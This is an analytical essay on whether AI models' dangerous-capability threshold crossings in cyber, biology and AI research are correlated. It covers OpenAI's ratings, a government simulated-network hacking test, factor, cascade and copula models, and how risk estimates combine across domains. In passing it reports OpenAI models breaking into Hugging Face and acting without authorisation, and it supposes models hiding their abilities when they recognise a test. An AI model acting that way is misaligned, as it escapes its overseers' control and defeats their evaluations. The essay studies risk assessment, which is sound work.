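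The harder biology tests in Astra's system card are more relevant to misuse, and they show a similar pattern. OpenAI uses four tests to look for signs of Critical capability, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On predicting how well variants of a gene therapy virus assemble, Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. On predicting how mutations change a human protein, Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about which viruses can enter which cells, Sol scored 0.43 and a version of Astra without refusals scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

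The size of Astra's improvement over Sol in general ability depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, the score rose only from 60.9 to 61.2, so a developer that screened models by that index would have expected roughly the same danger from both. Scores on some individual tests rose much more, from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and from 17.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. However, Live Science reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software.

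Progress may have depended more on the kind of work than on the domain. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at a command line, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, as large a jump as in most of the cyber tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, had agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra reached 83% of the published performance, and Sol reached 69%. But on two of SecureBio's other tests, Astra did no better than Sol, scoring 65.9% against 66.5% and 61.6% against 67.6%. Models improved most at long, practical computer work, which makes up most of a cyberattack but only part of a biology project.

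Astra also improved at AI research, but not enough to cross a threshold. It solved 78% of a set of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which was meaningfully better than Sol but still below the level that OpenAI associates with High.

Outside testing confirms the rise in cyber capability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The case for a Critical rating in September therefore depended heavily on the attacks that OpenAI's own experts had supervised.

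### The Zero Energy test

Stronger outside evidence came in December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does confidential commercial research, and has a single login system, a separate workstation for administrators and encrypted internal traffic. The model had to obtain an encrypted version of the system administrator's password. The institute's specialists spent five months building the test, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

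GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in 12 out of 12 independent runs less than 5% of the time. Its typical run took 15 hours and cost about $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network was also smaller and simpler than a real company's. It had no cloud services, real users or security team, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the network was probably better defended than many real ones, and the institute believes its results are more likely to understate than exaggerate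 what the models can do.

Ability may have improved less abruptly than a change from complete failure to complete success suggests. Errors compound over a long attack, as they do in a long biology project, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. On Irregular's scenarios, where Sol already succeeded about a quarter of the time, the success rate rose more gradually between the same two models.

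Only Astra got through the network, and it did so every time. This supports OpenAI's decision to put Sol and Astra on different cyber levels, and the institute agrees that the evidence fits Critical. The result also strengthens the contrast with biology, because biological capability hardly changed over the same two generations. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step change in biological capability.

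### How well each view fits

The ratings alone fit the general ability view well. If thresholds crossed later are assumed to be harder, every OpenAI model in the table that has crossed a harder threshold has also crossed the easier ones. No model reached High in cyber without High in biology, or High in AI self-improvement without Critical in cyber. A single ability rising steadily past four fixed thresholds would produce this pattern.

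But so would almost any company whose models seldom get worse. Nobody had published the order in advance. Because High in cyber has to come before Critical, the four crossings could have happened in twelve different orders. The general ability view could have fit any of them by assuming different levels of difficulty, so the order that occurred gives it little support.

Scores are a better test because they don't depend on where a company sets its thresholds, and they count against a strong version of the general ability view. Between Sol and Astra, cyber scores rose sharply while several biology scores barely changed. Poor biology tests could explain some of this difference. OpenAI suspects that models have saturated some of the tests for High, and a saturated test can't register an improvement. Saturation doesn't explain the results on the Critical tests, where Astra still has plenty of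 room to improve, though errors in the laboratory data may cap the scores that any model can reach.

A weaker version fits better. Cyberattack, AI research and computational biology all involve long tasks on a computer, and Astra improved at all three. A shared ability to do such tasks would explain why cyber and AI self-improvement ratings rose within months of each other in late 2026 while the biological rating did not change. It would also be consistent with Burnham's finding that skill at agentic tasks is partly independent of the general factor.

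People who stress separate obstacles would have expected the split between cyber and biology, and would expect biology to take longer to reach Critical, as it has so far. Their view fits the first crossing less well, because biology reached High before cyber. A reasonable explanation is that the High rating in biology was precautionary. But if biological ratings mostly reflect what OpenAI cannot rule out, the absence of a Critical rating in biology is also weaker evidence that the practical obstacles are holding.

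The order of crossings supports the cascade view the least. If crossing the AI R&D threshold set off the other crossings, it should have come early, but at OpenAI it came last. The order doesn't rule out a gradual version of the view, in which models speed up research before they reach that threshold. The intervals between crossings shrank from seven months to two and a half, as they would if research were getting faster. But the last interval is between thresholds in two different domains, and nobody knows how much they differ in difficulty.

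There is better evidence that a crossing can delay the next one, the opposite of what happens in a cascade. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it did not restart a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Thresholds are partly meant to cause such delays.

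### Few models and shared mistakes

The four threshold crossings in OpenAI's record all come from closely related models. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably retains whatever made GPT-6 Astra good at hacking, so the eight rows in the table are far from eight independent observations. Other companies' records are too different to add much evidence.

Cyber may have reached Critical before biology because cyber ability is growing faster, or because OpenAI set a threshold for it that is easier to reach. OpenAI calls its thresholds for three of the four Critical biology tests preliminary, and chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. If those experts had been more cautious, a model might already have reached Critical in biology.

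The verdicts in different domains may also be wrong for the same reasons. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might draw out more ability. Any such underestimate would probably affect every domain. Models that recognise they are being tested could also conceal abilities in all domains at once.

OpenAI corrects for refusals by counting them as right answers, which can overstate a model's capability. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right, so it passed the 80% expert benchmark only because of its refusals. If a company applied the same rule in every domain, training a model to be more cautious would push it towards several thresholds at once, even if it had learned nothing new.

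## How dependence between crossings is modelled

OpenAI's four crossings are too few to measure how strongly one crossing depends on another, let alone to show why. Simple mathematical models can still show what each explanation would imply. In a latent-factor model, a shared ability contributes to both crossings, while in a cascade model the first crossing makes the second more likely. The numbers in both models are illustrative, because nobody has estimated them for real AI systems.

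### A shared ability

Consider a developer that has not yet tested its next AI model. The latent-factor model splits the AI model's ability in each domain into a shared part and a specific part:

ability in domain i = √ρ·G + √(1 − ρ)·eᵢ

G is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly, and is the same in every domain, while eᵢ is specific to domain i. G and the eᵢ are all independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep the total variance at 1, so ρ is the correlation between abilities in any two domains. A crossing occurs when ability exceeds a cut-off. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) applies the same equation to companies that fail to pay their debts, with G as the state of the economy.

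Let each crossing have a 20% chance and let ρ be 0.7, close to the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. A standard normal variable has a 20% chance of exceeding 0.84, so the cut-off is 0.84. For a given value of G, the chance of a crossing is

Φ((√ρ·G − 0.84) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If G is 0, so that general ability turns out just as the developer expected, the chance is 6%. If G is 1, it is 50%, and if G is 2, it is 94%.

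With G fixed, only the specific parts can vary, and they are independent, so the chance of both crossings is the square of the chance of one. For those three values of G, the chance of both is 0.4%, 25% and 88%. The average over all values of G, weighted by how likely each is, is about 11%. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance of both would be 20% × 20%, or 4%.

Learning that the AI model has crossed one threshold therefore raises the chance that it has crossed the other from 20% to about 56% (11.3% divided by 20%). That chance would be 33% if ρ were 0.3 and 75% if ρ were 0.9. The value of ρ may well be lower among close rivals.

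The chance of at least one crossing is 20% + 20% − 11.3%, or about 29%, compared with 36% if the abilities were unrelated. The expected number of crossings is 0.4 in both cases, because the correlation doesn't change the 20% chance of each one. It raises the chance of both crossings and the chance of none.

### A rate that rises after the first crossing

The cascade model describes crossings over time. Let A be an AI R&D crossing and B a biological one. A occurs at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the chance of A in any short period is 0.2 times the period's length in years. B occurs at a rate of 0.1 a year before A and 0.3 a year after it. *Counterparty Risk and the Pricing of Defaultable Securities* (Jarrow and Yu, 2001) used rates of this kind for companies, with one firm's default changing the rate at which a business partner defaults.

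The chance of B within three years is easiest to calculate from the ways B could fail to occur. One is that neither crossing happens. Their combined rate before A occurs is 0.3 a year, so the chance that neither happens in three years is e^(−0.3 × 3) = e^(−0.9), or 40.7%.

The other possibility is that A happens at some time t and B never does. Nothing happens before t with probability e^(−0.3t), A then occurs at rate 0.2, and B stays away for the remaining 3 − t years with probability e^(−0.3(3 − t)). Adding this up over every possible t gives

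∫₀³ 0.2 · e^(−0.3t) · e^(−0.3(3 − t)) dt = 0.2 × 3 × e^(−0.9) = 24.4%

The integral is simple because the two exponents add up to −0.9 for every t. This happens only because the combined rate before A equals the rate of B after A. The chance that B does not occur is therefore 65.1%, and the chance that it does is 34.9%. If A had no effect on B, the chance of B would be 1 − e^(−0.3), or 25.9%.

The two kinds of dependence change the totals in different ways:

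| | Both crossings | At least one | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, unrelated abilities | 4% | 36% | 0.40 |
| Factor model, ρ = 0.7 | 11% | 29% | 0.40 |
| Cascade model, no link | 12% | 59% | 0.71 |
| Cascade model, with link | 21% | 59% | 0.80 |

In the cascade model, the link has no effect until A has happened, so it does not change the chance of at least one crossing. The link adds crossings that would not otherwise have occurred in the three years, whereas the correlation in the factor model only changes which crossings occur together.

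### Seeing a crossing and preventing one

In the cascade model, B has a 46% chance of occurring if A occurs within the three years and a 26% chance if A does not. Learning only that B occurred also raises the chance that A occurred from 45% to 59%, even though B never causes A.

A factor model with a correlation of about 0.33, and cut-offs that give A a 45% chance and B a 35% chance, can produce the same probabilities of A alone, B alone, both and neither. A researcher who knew only which crossings had happened by the end of the third year could not distinguish the two models, however many cases there were.

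The cascade and factor models differ when a company prevents A, for instance by leaving machine-learning research out of an AI model's training. In the cascade model, the chance of B falls from 35% to 26%, or from 35% to about 30% if the company prevents A for only the first of the three years. In the factor model, the chance of B stays at 35%, because A is only a sign of general ability, which the company has not changed.

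This would be easy to miss in the data, because in both models B has a 26% chance among cases where A happened not to occur. In the factor model, general ability was low in most of those cases, and preventing A in other cases does not lower it.

The best response to the same correlation therefore depends on which model is right. If the factor model is right, a company that wants to make B less likely has to limit general ability or train less on B. Lowering G by half a standard deviation would reduce the chance of A from 45% to 34% and of B from 35% to 25%. If the cascade model is right, the company could let A happen but keep the AI model out of research, which would hold the rate of B at 0.1 and its three-year chance at 26%. Under either model, the crossing of A is a good reason to test for B promptly.

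### Combining the two in a Bayesian network

Shared ability and a cascade could easily operate together, and a Bayesian network can represent both. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for setting cyber thresholds. The nodes of a network stand for uncertain quantities, and arrows, called edges, connect one node to another. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

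The smallest useful network here has three nodes: general ability, A and B. Arrows run from general ability to both crossings and from A to B. Let general ability have a 30% chance of being high, and let A have a 50% chance if it is high and a 10% chance if it is low. The chance of B depends on both:

| General ability | A has occurred | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| High | yes | 60% |
| High | no | 40% |
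| Low | yes | 20% |
| Low | no | 5% |

Before any tests, the chance of A is 22% and the chance of B is just under 20%. If evaluators then find that A has occurred, the chance that general ability is high rises from 30% to 68%, and the chance of B rises to 47%. If they find that A has not occurred, the chance of B falls to 12%. Jackson and colleagues use the term belief updating for the way new evidence about one node changes the probabilities at every node connected to it.

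Calculating the effect of preventing A requires deleting the arrow from general ability to A, because the company now decides whether A occurs. General ability keeps its original 30% chance of being high, and the chance of B becomes 15.5%. If the company forced A to occur, the chance of B would be 32%. The causal difference is therefore 16.5 percentage points, less than half of the 35-point gap between cases with and without A. The rest of the gap comes from general ability, which affects both A and B. This calculation is valid only if the arrows represent causes, which correlations alone cannot establish.

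If general test scores had already shown that general ability was high, the chance of B would be 50%, and learning of A would raise it only to 60%. In a network without the arrow from A to B, learning of A would then not change the chance of B.

Networks can also separate what an AI model can do from what evaluators conclude. Each ability and each verdict gets its own node, and a flaw in the testing method gets a node with arrows to every verdict.

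The arrows in a Bayesian network may not form a closed loop, which makes cascades with feedback harder to model. If AI research improves hacking, and know-how stolen through hacking improves AI research, a modeller needs a separate set of nodes for each year or each generation of AI models. The probability tables also grow quickly. With five domains and two states per node, a network where only general ability affects the crossings needs 11 probabilities. If each crossing can also depend on all the earlier ones, it needs 63. Modellers with little data will be tempted to leave out links between domains just to reduce the number of probabilities they have to estimate.

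Most published work so far covers a single domain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes cyber risk without AI and then with it, represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, and samples from it to estimate total risk. Jackson and colleagues work through AI-assisted phishing. They leave open whether to build one network per class of threshold or a single large one, and expect small and medium-sized networks to come first.

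That is sensible for a new method, but separate networks underestimate the chance of both crossings when the two are correlated. If one team estimates a 20% chance of a cyber crossing and another a 20% chance of a biological one, a company that multiplies them gets a 4% chance of both. With the correlation in the first example, the correct figure is 11%. Giving the two networks a common node for general ability would remove most of this error without joining the rest of the networks.

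Jackson and colleagues cite useful precedents from outside AI. Khakzad and others (2013) modelled how a small failure in one unit of an industrial plant can spread into a major disaster. Jackson and colleagues also cite work on ship collisions, which are also too rare to supply good statistics. Fault trees, the older method of tracing an accident back to combinations of failed parts, fit AI less well. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems can fail in new ways that were not in the diagram, and that engineers cannot divide these systems into parts with known failure rates.

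Most of the probabilities in such a network would have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observed cases. An estimate of 40% with a weight of ten cases counts as four crossings in ten. If two AI models were then tested and both crossed the threshold, the estimate would become six in twelve, or 50%. This shows exactly how new evidence changes the estimate, but two closely related AI models shouldn't count as two full cases.

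Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, to precise probabilities when there is no historical data. This seems wise for links between domains, because it is more useful to know whether a conclusion holds for every plausible strength of the link than to have one exact answer based on a guess. Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to check whether a network, given earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. OpenAI's crossings allow only a very weak version of this check.

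### When both crossings are unlikely

The factor model uses a normal distribution mainly for convenience, and the choice matters most for rare crossings. To study dependence separately, statisticians use a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another, whatever their individual distributions. If F(x) is the probability that the first ability is at most x, and H(y) the probability that the second is at most y, then the probability that both hold is C(F(x), H(y)), where C is the copula. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the tools for estimating AI risk.

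Two copulas can have the same correlation but give different probabilities of extreme values occurring together. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warn that correlation is a natural measure of dependence only for the normal distribution and its close relatives, and that people often assume its properties hold elsewhere. With a normal copula, unless the correlation is perfect, the chance of a second crossing given the first falls towards zero as both cut-offs rise, so sufficiently extreme events become nearly independent.

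One way to produce a t copula is to multiply both abilities by the same random scale, so that occasionally both are much further from their averages than usual. For AI, this would mean that some generations surprise forecasters far more than others, in every domain at once, perhaps because of an unexpected breakthrough in training. Large surprises are more frequent when the copula has fewer degrees of freedom. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) describes a grouped version that allows dependence to vary more between variables, which might suit a case where cyber and AI R&D surprise forecasters together but biology does not.

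The table gives the chance of a second crossing given the first, with ρ = 0.7 and, for the t copula, four degrees of freedom.

| Chance of each crossing | Normal copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 58% |
| 5% | 39% | 48% |
| 1% | 27% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 40% |

The choice of copula hardly matters for thresholds that the next AI model has a fair chance of reaching, but for Critical thresholds that a company considers very unlikely to be reached, the normal copula could understate the chance that the model crosses two such thresholds by a third or more.

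Data on ordinary cases don't settle which copula to use, even for currency traders, who have far more data than AI developers. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, found that most pairs of currencies and of major stocks were compatible with a normal copula. But they could not rule out a t copula with enough degrees of freedom, and they calculated that a normal copula might miss up to three in five of the extreme events that happen together.

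Normal factor models can overstate extremes as well as understate them. Mori fitted one to Moody's yearly counts of company defaults from 1920 to 2023, adjusted for the changing number of companies. For the worst 1% of years, the fitted model implied an average of 221 defaults, compared with 180 in the data, although one or two years largely determine the observed figure. A developer would do better to calculate the chance of crossing both thresholds under several copulas than to always use the t copula.

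### What company defaults show about telling the models apart

Economists have tried for decades to learn whether companies default together because of shared conditions or because one default causes another. Their experience suggests what kind of data AI researchers would need to answer the same question about threshold crossings.

Yearly default totals provide fairly little evidence about whether defaults are linked by a common cause or by contagion. Mori compared a factor model with two models of contagion, and the factor model fitted the 104 yearly counts best. Mori warns that this does not prove a common cause, since any process that makes the default probability vary in the same way from year to year would produce identical counts. Mori then added contagion to the varying default probability. A version in which every default raises the risk for other companies improved the fit substantially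 for risky companies, but only marginally for safe ones, which seldom default.

In another version, the first infectious default adds a fixed amount of risk and later ones add no more. This is closer to the cascade model above, where the rate of B rises once. This version did not improve the fit at all for all companies together or for safe companies, because variation between years could account for the same data. A cascade with a single trigger may therefore be particularly hard to detect from totals.

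The timing of individual defaults is more informative. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) tested whether American companies' defaults from 1979 to 2004 were correlated only as much as known shared factors implied. They were more correlated than that, but the cause could have been either contagion or a shared factor that nobody had measured. *Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) also allowed for hidden factors and still found strong evidence of contagion.

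AI researchers will probably face the same ambiguity as Das and colleagues. If biological scores rise faster after an AI R&D crossing, the crossing may have caused the change, or a new training method may have improved both capabilities. Researchers are unlikely to have enough crossings to resolve this ambiguity the way Azizpour and colleagues did, so they will need experiments and better measurements of each AI model.

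### Repeated tests of the same models

One such measurement is a fixed set of tests in several domains, given to every new AI model. Scores on these tests carry much more information than crossings. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.33 and the cut-offs are those of the matched factor model. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 180 independent AI models for an 80% chance of detecting the dependence from crossings alone, and about 70 if they used scores. One developer can supply far fewer than 70.

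If shared ability fully explains the correlation between cyber and biology scores, cyber scores should not help to predict biology scores among AI models with the same G. But researchers have to estimate G from other tests, and a small error in the estimate can leave a correlation that looks like a direct link between the two abilities. If ρ is 0.7 and the estimate correlates with the true G at 0.9, the two abilities would still correlate at about 0.31 after researchers had adjusted for the estimate. Some remaining correlation is therefore weak evidence of a cascade.

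Differences between companies can help distinguish a cascade from a shared cause. In a cascade from AI R&D to biology, progress in biology should speed up most at companies whose research relies most on AI, whereas a training method that spreads across the industry would raise biology scores at all of them. The evidence for a cascade would be stronger if a company stopped using AI for part of its research, for reasons unrelated to biology, and its biology scores then grew more slowly than its competitors'.

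### Training aimed at one domain

In the factor model, extra training in one domain changes only the specific part, eᵢ, and leaves the other domains as they were. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fits this, because its additional biology training did not improve its hacking. Axios gives no biology results for the OpenAI models whose hacking scores rose quickly in late 2025, so we can't tell from its reporting whether their biology capability stayed the same.

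A fair test would give copies of one AI model the same amount of extra training, each in a single subject (cyber, biology or something harmless), and then test every copy in both cyber and biology. If cyber training improved performance in biology more than the harmless training did, the two domains would share a skill, which is a common cause and not a cascade.

Such an experiment could not detect a cascade through AI research, which would affect the next generation of models and not the copies. To detect one, a company could randomly assign research projects to teams with and without AI assistance, then measure how much each project improved later models in each domain. This would be expensive, and companies have a commercial reason to give all their teams AI. But it would measure the link directly, and companies could restrict the biology tests to harmless tasks.

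### Forecasts conditional on a crossing

Where experiments are impractical, experts can estimate how much one crossing would change the chance of another. Most public forecasts on thresholds treat each domain separately. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) covers OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds in cyber, and Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) covers the same levels in biology. Each had only one forecaster. The predicted dates were April 2026 for High in both domains, April 2027 for Critical in cyber and August 2027 for Critical in biology.

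OpenAI declared the first three of these crossings between two and nine months earlier than those dates. Faster general progress than forecast would tend to produce errors in the same direction, but three errors on two questions with one forecaster each are hardly evidence of it, particularly since OpenAI made its first biological declaration the month the questions opened.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* provides a better template. It reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The study covered thirteen ability scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity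 risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The median respondent expected AI models to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests soon showed that they already had. The conditional estimate was still useful after that date proved wrong, because it did not depend on when the ability would arrive. This is an advantage in a field where forecasts of timing go out of date quickly.

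The study's conditions concern biology, and its outcome is an epidemic rather than a second threshold. To study correlated thresholds, researchers would ask experts how likely a developer's models are to cross a biological threshold within a year, and then how likely that would be if the models had just crossed a cyber threshold. A large difference between the answers would show that experts expect the crossings to be correlated, but it wouldn't explain why they expect this.

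To find out why forecasters' answers change, researchers would need to ask them two further questions. In the first, they would give forecasters the AI model's general test scores as well as telling them about the cyber crossing. If the crossing no longer changed the forecasters' answer, they would be treating it only as a sign of general ability. In the second, researchers would ask them to suppose that the company had crossed its AI R&D threshold but kept AI out of its research for the year. Forecasters who believed in a cascade should then give a lower chance of a biological crossing than if the company used AI freely. The answers would still be opinions, but researchers could compare them with later test results to see which forecasters had predicted the dates more accurately and which had the better explanation.

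## How risk assessments add up harm across domains

To compare a model that is very dangerous in one domain with a model that is moderately dangerous in three, a developer or regulator needs a common measure of harm and a way to combine the domains. The usual approach is to estimate the expected harm in each domain and add the estimates. Addition works in more cases than one might think, but it fails when one harm makes another worse or more likely.

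### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues divide misuse into pathways, each of which is a particular kind of attack by a particular kind of attacker. For each pathway,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, subtract one from the other, and add up the differences for all the pathways.

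Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, expected harm becomes $300 million, so AI adds $200 million. If AI also adds $50 million through another pathway, the total added harm is $250 million.

For cyber, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that AI would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public online service. About 73% of this increase comes from phishing, common malware and other high-volume crime that takes little skill. The $68 billion figure is only illustrative, because most of the inputs are their own estimates and the starting figure has a 90%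 range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

They use the same formula for biology but measure harm in casualties, and they do not estimate the number of attempts or the harm from each success. There have been too few sophisticated biological attacks to check such estimates against. For AI R&D, they don't calculate expected harm. They propose a threshold that a model would cross by making AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

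The published total therefore covers only one of the three domains. Anterola and colleagues expect faster AI progress to increase all misuse risks, but their total doesn't include this effect. A combined figure would require estimating the missing parts and converting deaths into dollars, for example with the values governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death.

### Dependence within one attack

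A cyberattack has several stages, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. Anterola and colleagues multiply together the chance of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. This gives the exact chance that the whole attack succeeds if those conditional chances are right. But in the cyber model they do not adjust the chances for the type of attacker, and they state that "cross-stage correlation is neglected".

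The error can be large. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5% for the whole attack. The true figure is 36.5%, because anyone who gets past the first stage is probably skilled.

Ignoring correlation has the opposite effect when an attacker needs only one of several methods to work. Anterola and colleagues assume an attacker can get in through either phishing or a software flaw, and they combine the two chances as if they were independent. If each method worked 90% of the time against the badly defended half of companies and 10% of the time against the rest, this calculation would give a 75% chance of getting in. The true chance would be 59%, because the two methods would mostly work against the same companies.

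Ignoring correlation between stages probably distorts the $68 billion figure less than these examples suggest. For mid-level attackers, Anterola and colleagues take the success rate from a test of complete attacks on a simulated network, which Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. That rate already reflects any correlation between the stages of an attack. In their biology model, each stage's chance of success depends on the type of attacker, so a team with good laboratory skills does better at every stage that requires them. They acknowledge that experts may disagree about whether such estimates fully capture the dependence between stages.

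Pathways can also depend on one another, as when criminals use stolen passwords to start a ransomware attack. Adding the two pathways separately could count the same loss twice or miss that more password theft leads to more ransomware. Anterola and colleagues treat pathways as separate to keep the calculation transparent, but they recommend that a mature model use an attack tree, a branching diagram of how attacks can unfold, and weight the harm from each final outcome by its probability.

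### The method behind the calculation

The approach comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. Modellers first choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, and choose indicators of AI ability, usually benchmark scores. They then ask experts how each part would change as the indicators rise, and combine the answers by simulation.

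Murray and colleagues deliberately exclude some kinds of dependence. To keep models simple, they advise against including steps where different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths. They also do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. These limits are sensible for a method that relies on experts answering one narrow question at a time, but they leave no obvious way to model a sequence in which a cyberattack makes a biological attack more damaging.

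Some dependence comes from the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a model that can solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder, and to estimate how likely an attacker using it would be to complete a given step. They encourage the experts to infer what else the model could do. An expert who believes that one general ability underlies many skills will probably raise many estimates on learning that the model can solve a single difficult task.

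A company could apply the method to cyber and biology separately. Once it had good test results for a model in both domains, it would not need to know how closely the two abilities usually correlate. The correlation would still matter for models it had not yet tested and for errors that the tests share.

Correlation can also change expected harm within a single pathway, because the formula multiplies uncertain quantities. Suppose attackers will make either 100 or 300 attempts and either 10% or 30% will succeed, with the two values of each equally likely. If the two quantities are independent, the expected number of successes is 200 × 20%, or 40. If both depend on the model's capability, so that they are either both low or both high, there will be either 10 successes or 90, and the expected number is 50. A simulation that draws the two quantities separately would give 40 in either case.

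*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine cyber scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists the four quantities that AI can change in these models: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step and the size of the harm. The main indicators are two cyber benchmarks, so a model with high scores can raise many of the estimates at once. Because the method was applied only to cyber scenarios, the results don't show how cyber and biological harms combine.

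### When correlation changes the total

The factor model in the previous section had two crossings with a 20% chance each. Suppose each crossing leads to 1 unit of harm and the harms add. Expected harm is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, however strongly the crossings are correlated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that one can add expected values without assuming independence. The harms must be in the same units and cover the same period, and no loss can be counted twice.

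Correlation leaves expected harm at 0.4 units but makes both extremes more likely. If the crossings are independent, there is a 64% chance of no harm and a 4% chance of 2 units. With the shared ability in the factor model, these chances rise to 71% and 11%. A company that wanted less than a 5% chance of both harms would therefore meet its target only if the crossings were independent.

The difference grows with the number of pathways. If the harm from each of ten pathways has a standard deviation of $5 billion, the total has a standard deviation of about $16 billion when they are independent and $50 billion when they are perfectly correlated. Anterola and colleagues give single figures and leave simulating ranges to later work. Correlation between pathways would not have changed their total, but it would greatly affect the spread of the total in a version with ranges.

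California's SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the damage from a single incident, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare their annual total with the $1 billion figure, but they warn that the comparison is rough because most of the total comes from small crimes that would never come close to the threshold. Such a total is a poor guide to the chance of a single enormous loss.

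If two harms together are worse than the sum of the two, correlation raises expected harm as well. Let s be the extra harm when both occur. Then

expected harm = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + (chance of both) × s

If the two crossings together cause 4 units of harm, s is 2. Expected harm is then 0.48 if the crossings are independent and about 0.63 if the chance of both is 11.3%, the factor model's unrounded result. If together they cause less than 2 units, s is negative and correlation lowers expected harm.

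| Harm if both crossings occur | Independent (4% chance of both) | Correlated (11.3%) | Always together (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 2 units | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 units | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 10 units | 0.72 | 1.30 | 2.00 |

### Why harms might not simply add

When harms are more than additive, the most likely reason is that societies use the same people and equipment to deal with different emergencies. Suppose that a region has 1,000 spare hospital beds. A cyberattack that closes one hospital sends 700 patients to the others, and a disease outbreak produces 800 patients. Assessors who considered each event separately would find no shortage, but if both happened at once, 500 people would have no bed.

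Sienicki and Sienicki describe several effects of this kind. Damage to infrastructure can interrupt communications and make it harder to coordinate a response. Economic losses can leave less money for repairs. False information during an emergency can stop people from following good advice. They do not argue that such combinations are more likely to cause a catastrophe than one very large event.

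All these effects depend on the two events overlapping, so the figure of 4 units for both crossings holds only if the events overlap a good deal or an attacker plans the overlap.

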